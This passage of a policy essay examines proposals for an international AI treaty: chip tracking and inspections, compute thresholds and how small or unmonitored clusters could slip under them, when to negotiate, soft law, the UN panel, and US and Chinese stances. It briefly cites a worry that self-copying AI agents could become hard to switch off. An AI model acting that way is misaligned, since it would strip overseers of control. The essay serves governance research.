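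### Finding the chips and watching them

Verification starts with knowing where the chips are. Scholefield and colleagues sort the methods into four groups and consider customs and financial intelligence the most feasible. Chip makers and sellers would report transfers, and investigators would follow shipments and payments. Remote sensing comes next, using satellites and infrared cameras to look for large data centres. On-site inspections are harder, although the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows them at short notice when one party suspects another of a violation. Hardware-based methods are the least feasible for now. They include giving each chip a unique identifier and building in software that detects when chips have been connected without permission. Governments might also have to modify or retire chips already in use.

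Scher and colleagues would track existing chips as well as new ones. Although new chips will soon outnumber old ones, the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, whatever their share of the total. Each government would suspect the other of holding some back from a voluntary handover, so intelligence agencies and police would have to look for existing chips using supply-chain records, electricity use, informants and inspections. Once the chips were in monitored facilities, inspectors would need continuing physical access to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. Remote methods are too immature to replace inspectors, partly because an owner could refuse to update a chip's software.

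Under this draft, American developers would open their code and data to Chinese inspectors, and Chinese developers would open theirs to American inspectors, which puts both sides' secrets at risk. To limit leaks, the draft would require access to be logged and forbid inspectors to take data away. The list of approved techniques may also help a little, since a run that used only those techniques would contain fewer secret methods, though its data might still be valuable. Scher and colleagues accept this risk, and the risk that parts of their scheme could help authoritarian governments, because they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

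### What the limits allow

The length of a training run is its total compute divided by the combined useful speed of its chips. An H100 achieves perhaps 40 percent of its peak speed in practice, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A thousand of them perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

| Total training compute (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
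|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 7 hours | 18 days |
| 10²³ | 3 days | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 5 years |

MIRI's draft would let anyone keep up to 16 chips unmonitored. A secret training run on those chips would need five years to exceed the main limit, which looks impractical, as Scher and colleagues intended. But the same cluster could pass the reporting threshold in 18 days and the limit on post-training in about six months. The chip rule therefore protects the ban on large runs much better than it protects the two lower limits. Miotti and Wasil's cap of 10²¹ FLOP would be harder still to police, since a single chip could reach it in 29 days.

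These times also assume that algorithms do not improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold a year, or roughly tenfold in two years. At that pace, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²³ after two years and 10²² after four to hold capability constant. Sixteen chips could reach the first reduced limit in six months and the second in 18 days. If governments still wanted an illegal run to take five years, they would have to cut the unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to fewer than two, and then to a fraction of one. They would then be monitoring ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. This is their main reason for restricting research, and it is a strong one, because a compute cap without such restrictions would work only temporarily.

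Frequent revision helps only up to a point. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute cap, but within a year better algorithms might make it possible to train the same model with a third of the compute. Other researchers have suggested a review every couple of months. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

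Even a well-adjusted threshold measures capability only roughly. Miotti noted on the podcast that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Developers can also add capability after the main training run. MIRI's post-training limit addresses part of this by capping compute at 10²³ FLOP, only 2.5 percent of what went into DeepSeek-R1. The limit does not cover methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, such as writing better prompts or giving the model more computing time for each question. OpenAI's o1 showed that more computing time can improve the answers considerably.

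Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. That would require more invasive checks. In November 2025 they judged that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. A year has passed, and the agreement would now also have to deal with every model that companies have trained since.

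### China and the problem of a state that leaves

Phase 0 of "A Narrow Path" relies on regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". A 2025 critique of the plan argued that China's political system does not offer this independence. A regulator under pressure from the central government, local officials and industry might at first overlook a small omission in a report and eventually tolerate a forbidden project.

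Local officials' incentives can differ from Beijing's, because growth, investment and prestige advance their careers. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. An AI company that brought jobs and prestige to a province might enjoy similar protection. Companies might also evade the compute limits, with only weak internal oversight to stop them. China has more reason to comply while it depends on foreign chips than it will once it can make enough advanced chips itself.

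To address these objections, the critique proposes that treaty designers ask for competence and openness to inspection instead of independence, as in China's civil nuclear sector, where the IAEA works alongside Chinese agencies that answer to the Communist Party. Central or international inspectors should also be able to bypass local officials. Incentives to stay should start at once, not in Phase 1. They could include market access, chips, leading roles in GUARD and a share of the profits from safe AI, along with sanctions for states that leave.

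Most of this critique is persuasive, and it applies beyond China. An American administration could also pressure a regulator to protect a leading company, and even according to the critique, the United States may currently be the bigger obstacle to an agreement. MIRI's draft answers the first two objections better than "A Narrow Path" does because it depends less on the good faith of domestic regulators. Each power's inspectors watch the other's facilities, and either power can refuse a training run.

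It does much less about a government that openly withdraws. Inspectors can report that a state has expelled them, but the state still has the chips. At the speed assumed above, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit, in about 29 days. The other members would have roughly that long to agree on a response, which under MIRI's draft could escalate from sanctions to disrupting the project. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and rely on strong verification and willingness to enforce the agreement to deter states from leaving.

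## Whether to negotiate a treaty now or begin with voluntary institutions

Supporters of these proposals disagree about when governments should adopt them. Ho and colleagues compared options without calling for immediate action. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders expected that an agency would be needed "eventually". Cass-Beggs and colleagues want states to adopt the CIGI framework convention and its first protocols "as soon as possible" and improve them later. ControlAI and MIRI want governments to prohibit superintelligence now.

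How soon a treaty should be signed is a separate question from how strict it should be. The CIGI convention would leave low-risk AI to national law, so a government that considers today's models harmless could still want to sign early. MIRI's draft would forbid training runs that companies already carry out, so a government would have to be much more worried about AI before signing it.

### The argument for starting now

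Cass-Beggs and colleagues and ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, give overlapping reasons for haste. Together they make this argument:

1. Dangerous systems may arrive before a treaty negotiation of normal length ends. Miotti and the CIGI group both think so, although in 2024 the CIGI group called the chance of such systems within a few years small.
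2. If people lost control of a very capable system, they might never regain it. Both make this claim too.
3. Governments can monitor a ban more easily today than they will be able to later, according to Miotti.
4. Countries and companies will promise to share the gains from AI more readily before they have them, according to Cass-Beggs and colleagues.
5. Rules prepared in advance are likely to be better than rules written in an emergency, so both want institutions in place before anyone needs them.
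6. Governments should therefore start negotiating before they are sure that the danger is close.

The claim about losing control rests partly on how people might use AI agents. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that operators could struggle to switch off agents that had become part of financial markets or that copied themselves quickly. Experts disagree about how likely this is. However, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute said in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. This is evidence of how little is known more than of danger, but that lack of knowledge matters when a mistake could be permanent.

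Miotti's point about monitoring is the most concrete of the five. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines TSMC needs, and most of the leading designs come from Nvidia. Large data centres are also easy to see. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025. Miotti expects better algorithms and smaller, more efficient hardware to make monitoring harder, possibly within a few years. The falling compute requirements that MIRI cites support this expectation. This is a reason to negotiate soon even if superintelligence is decades away, but only for agreements that rely on counting chips.

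Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite the Windfall Clause as an example of an early promise to share gains. Under it, AI companies would commit to donate profits above a certain level, such as one percent of world economic output. Such a promise is easier to make while nobody knows who will have to pay. The likely payers are now easier to guess, and most of them are American, so the best time to secure the promise has probably passed, and securing it will become harder.

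The summer of 2026 offers some evidence about rules made in a hurry. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April because it could carry out cyberattacks. By Miotti's account, the Trump administration first set up voluntary reviews of new models and then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Mythos and its scaled-back version, Fable 5. Anthropic had to disable both, and foreign customers lost access overnight under a rule their governments had no part in writing. Anthropic restored Fable 5 around the start of July. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes this as improvised regulation and cites a second case that summer, involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

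On the other hand, emergencies can create political will that preparation does not. On one reading of nuclear history, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers felt vulnerable. Governments could therefore prepare a text and wait for a chance to use it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose writing model versions of the convention and its protocols and testing them against different scenarios. This would be useful even to a government that does not yet intend to sign anything.

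### Whether there is time for a normal negotiation

The Council of Europe took about two and a half years to negotiate its convention, which is still not in force more than two years later. At the same pace, a negotiation that began in January 2027 would produce a text in mid-2029, and in late summer 2031 that text would still lack the ratifications it needed to enter into force. The IAEA was founded faster, less than four years after Eisenhower's speech. On that schedule, an AI agency would be founded in 2030.

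Forecast dates have moved closer in the meantime. In 2023 the OpenAI leaders spoke of ten years, and in 2024 "A Narrow Path" spoke of three to 15. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told leaders to expect models that surpass people in most domains within one to two years, TechRound reports. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said three to five. At an earlier summit in India, Altman said that early versions of true superintelligence could be only a couple of years away, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). A treaty negotiated at the Council of Europe's pace would not have a text by Amodei's dates or be in force by Hassabis's.

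These people sell AI, which is a reason to discount their dates. But the British government, which does not, also thinks frontier AI is advancing much faster than anyone expected, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The government relied partly on conversations with the heads of AI companies, but also on a briefing from its own AI Security Institute.

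So the executives' predicted dates seem to warrant some skepticism, but they shouldn't be dismissed. Nobody can tell from fast progress alone when a system could escape human control, but that progress does weaken the argument that governments can wait because AI forecasts usually predict advances too early.

Short timelines also count against a treaty. If Amodei is right, an ordinary negotiation started now will finish too late, and governments would do better with an emergency deal between Washington and Beijing or with national controls they can impose within months. If superintelligence is 30 years off, governments have time to build trust first. The case for opening treaty talks now is strongest if dangerous systems are perhaps four to ten years away.

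### The case for soft law first

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and Huw Roberts and colleagues, in *Global AI Governance: Barriers and Pathways Forward* (2024), doubt that a comprehensive treaty is feasible. States see AI as central to their rivalries, disagree about which problems matter most, and ratify treaties slowly. Both papers favour building on existing bodies, norms and standards.

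There are good arguments for starting with voluntary institutions. States can agree on a standard in months and revise it when a new kind of model appears. Companies, which know the most about the technology, can take part directly. Soft law can also change behaviour, as the growing compliance with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations shows. And a treaty would need much of the same groundwork. The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose depends on tests that nobody yet knows how to make reliable, and national institutes can work on those tests without a treaty. Five years of negotiations would achieve less than this work if the United States then refused to ratify the text.

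Early rules may also fix the wrong limits. The lowest compute cap proposed in 2023, 10²¹ FLOP, would have outlawed models that now look harmless, and the relation between compute and capability is only an observed pattern. The usual reply is to let an official body adjust the limit. Scholefield and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act, President Biden's executive order and a Californian bill, SB 1047, all did this. The Act gave the job to the EU's AI Office, the order to the Secretary of Commerce and the bill to a state agency. Only the EU's version survives, since Trump revoked the order and California's governor vetoed the bill. A treaty body would need its members' consent to change a limit that hurt one of them, which is harder than amending a regulation.

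Another objection is that a strong agency would concentrate power. This objection is strongest against an agency that runs a joint laboratory, as in the CIGI plan. An agency that can only inspect and report is much less dangerous, though it would still gather a lot of sensitive information. Supporters of a treaty can also answer that power is already concentrated. Cass-Beggs and colleagues observe that a small number of people in a few companies now make choices that could affect everyone.

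The case for soft law is weakest where companies can gain by cheating. A voluntary standard can help companies that want to be careful and don't know how, but it can't do much about a company that knows how and expects to lose the market if it slows down. In mid-2026, analysts writing for the Brookings Institution urged the G7 to accept the AI companies' offer to help set standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

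One possible compromise between a universal treaty and none is to start with a small group of states. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group adopt the safety protocol and bring everyone else in later. Miotti imagines members banning superintelligence at home and using export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside the group who tried to build it. This is more plausible for AI than for most technologies because the chip industry is so concentrated, but the group would need the United States, which has Nvidia's chip designs and many of the leading AI developers. Without the United States, the group could study risks and agree on standards, but it could hardly enforce a ban.

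The other compromise is a framework convention, which lets states settle numerical limits later and so reduces the risk of setting the wrong ones. It doesn't remove the delay, as the Council of Europe's experience shows, or the risk that governments adopt the parent treaty but never agree on the limits.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN has taken the voluntary route. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's task is to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits in annual reports that do not prescribe policy. The Dialogue is a forum where governments, companies and researchers discuss how to respond. It first met in New York on 25 September 2025 (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*), and the Assembly scheduled further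 sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

The two bodies therefore produce assessments and discussion. The panel cannot make a company hand over a model or its test results, so it depends on what developers publish or volunteer. The Dialogue cannot oblige a state to adopt a standard, and neither body can inspect, license or punish. Under the CIGI plan, by contrast, a scientific commission's rating could send a model to the international laboratory or stop it altogether.

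The climate precedent gives some support for beginning with voluntary institutions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later, though they had begun to want one before the assessment came out. At a Security Council debate on AI in September 2025, one speaker warned that "the window is closing" (UN News, 2025). A year later, the UN had moved no closer to binding limits on frontier AI. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, judged in September 2026 that the UN was not leading the global discussion but still had a place in it (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

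### Bans at home and agreements abroad

National politicians moved faster than the UN in 2026, though towards a different goal. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they asked him to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement, starting with "a coalition of the willing". The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reports that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, has also called for domestic restrictions and an international agreement.

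US Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

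Some voters may support bills like these but not a treaty, because a national ban keeps control at home and they might dislike foreign inspectors. A national ban needs no foreign consent and can start as soon as the legislature passes it, but it leaves developers in other countries free to continue. An American ban would cover many of the leading developers, while a British one would cover Google DeepMind's London headquarters and little other frontier development.

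The British government takes roughly the opposite of a ban-first position. It rejected Sobel's bill, and within days Burnham was offering Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November, Burnham announced that he was aiming for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office lists its four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI stays out of the hands of bad actors.

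Burnham hopes that G20 leaders will sign the compact in November 2027. G20 agreements are normally political commitments, so the compact would probably be soft law. Its four guardrails don't cap compute or forbid superintelligence, although a strict reading of the first might rule out a system that nobody knows how to control. The compact is therefore an international effort, but not the kind of agreement the 70 lawmakers wanted.

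The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for the scenario *AI 2027*, wants an international deal without a permanent ban. In a later essay, which Axios' *First look* describes, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors recommend a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. Companies in several countries would scale up slowly, and superintelligence would arrive around 2040. Developers would disclose everything except the model weights so that outsiders could check their work. This would require less of governments than MIRI's halt, but it may be as hard to verify, because inspectors would have to tell slow progress from fast. Kokotajlo and his co-authors know that Washington may ignore them, but he says it is still good to recommend what would actually be good.

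### What OpenAI says now

OpenAI still talks about an international agency, but increasingly one led by the United States. Early in 2026 Altman told the summit in India that the world "may need something like an IAEA" that could respond quickly to change. In a *Financial Times* article on 1 July, he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, assess risks impartially and give members that followed the rules access to the technology. His three models were the IAEA, aviation safety and financial standards. SiliconANGLE notes that the proposal did not settle how the rules would be enforced.

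By 21 September, two days before Altman addressed the UN Security Council, OpenAI was calling for a US-led coalition on AI safety (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). Altman told the council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable and that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, better ways to verify what models can do, and international reporting of serious incidents. Of these, only the weapons agreements would clearly need a treaty.

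About a month later, Altman and OpenAI's staff discussed three ways to govern superintelligence, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. An agency like the IAEA could inspect the most advanced developers once their models reached a certain capability, the leading laboratories could merge, or one company could get far enough ahead to stop the rest. Altman preferred the agency and rejected the last option, but he also said OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for others to coordinate.

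That makes voluntary restraint look fragile, and it is a better argument for binding rules than most of what company leaders have said in public. Many of their employees seem to agree that companies need outside help. In July, more than 1,200 people at leading AI laboratories, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

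On 30 November Altman and Brockman, who co-wrote the 2023 post, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" and offer a starting point for shared safety standards, but insist that companies must keep building smarter AI. In 2023 they had instead suggested limiting how fast capability grows. Inspectors would find a limit relative to people harder to apply than a limit measured in FLOP.

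### The United States and China

The US government has rejected even a new American-led institution. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure". He wanted countries to build their own expertise and share best practices. That same month Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Trump's tone has since softened a little, but Bloomberg reported that in November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation".

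China sounds more willing. Fu Cong, its UN ambassador, wanted tighter regulation, ways to respond to AI emergencies, and more cooperation between countries. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Fu also warned against an "us-vs.-them clique" in technology and urged countries to promote open-source models. Both points would complicate the treaty proposals, because a US-led forum resembles the clique Fu warned against, and no agency can recall a dangerous model once people around the world have downloaded it.

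The US and Chinese governments are at least talking about AI. Before President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. During the visit, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. A notification mechanism would tell each side about the other's incidents but would not limit which AI systems either may train. It could still give officials on both sides some practice in exchanging sensitive information about AI, which every serious verification scheme would require.
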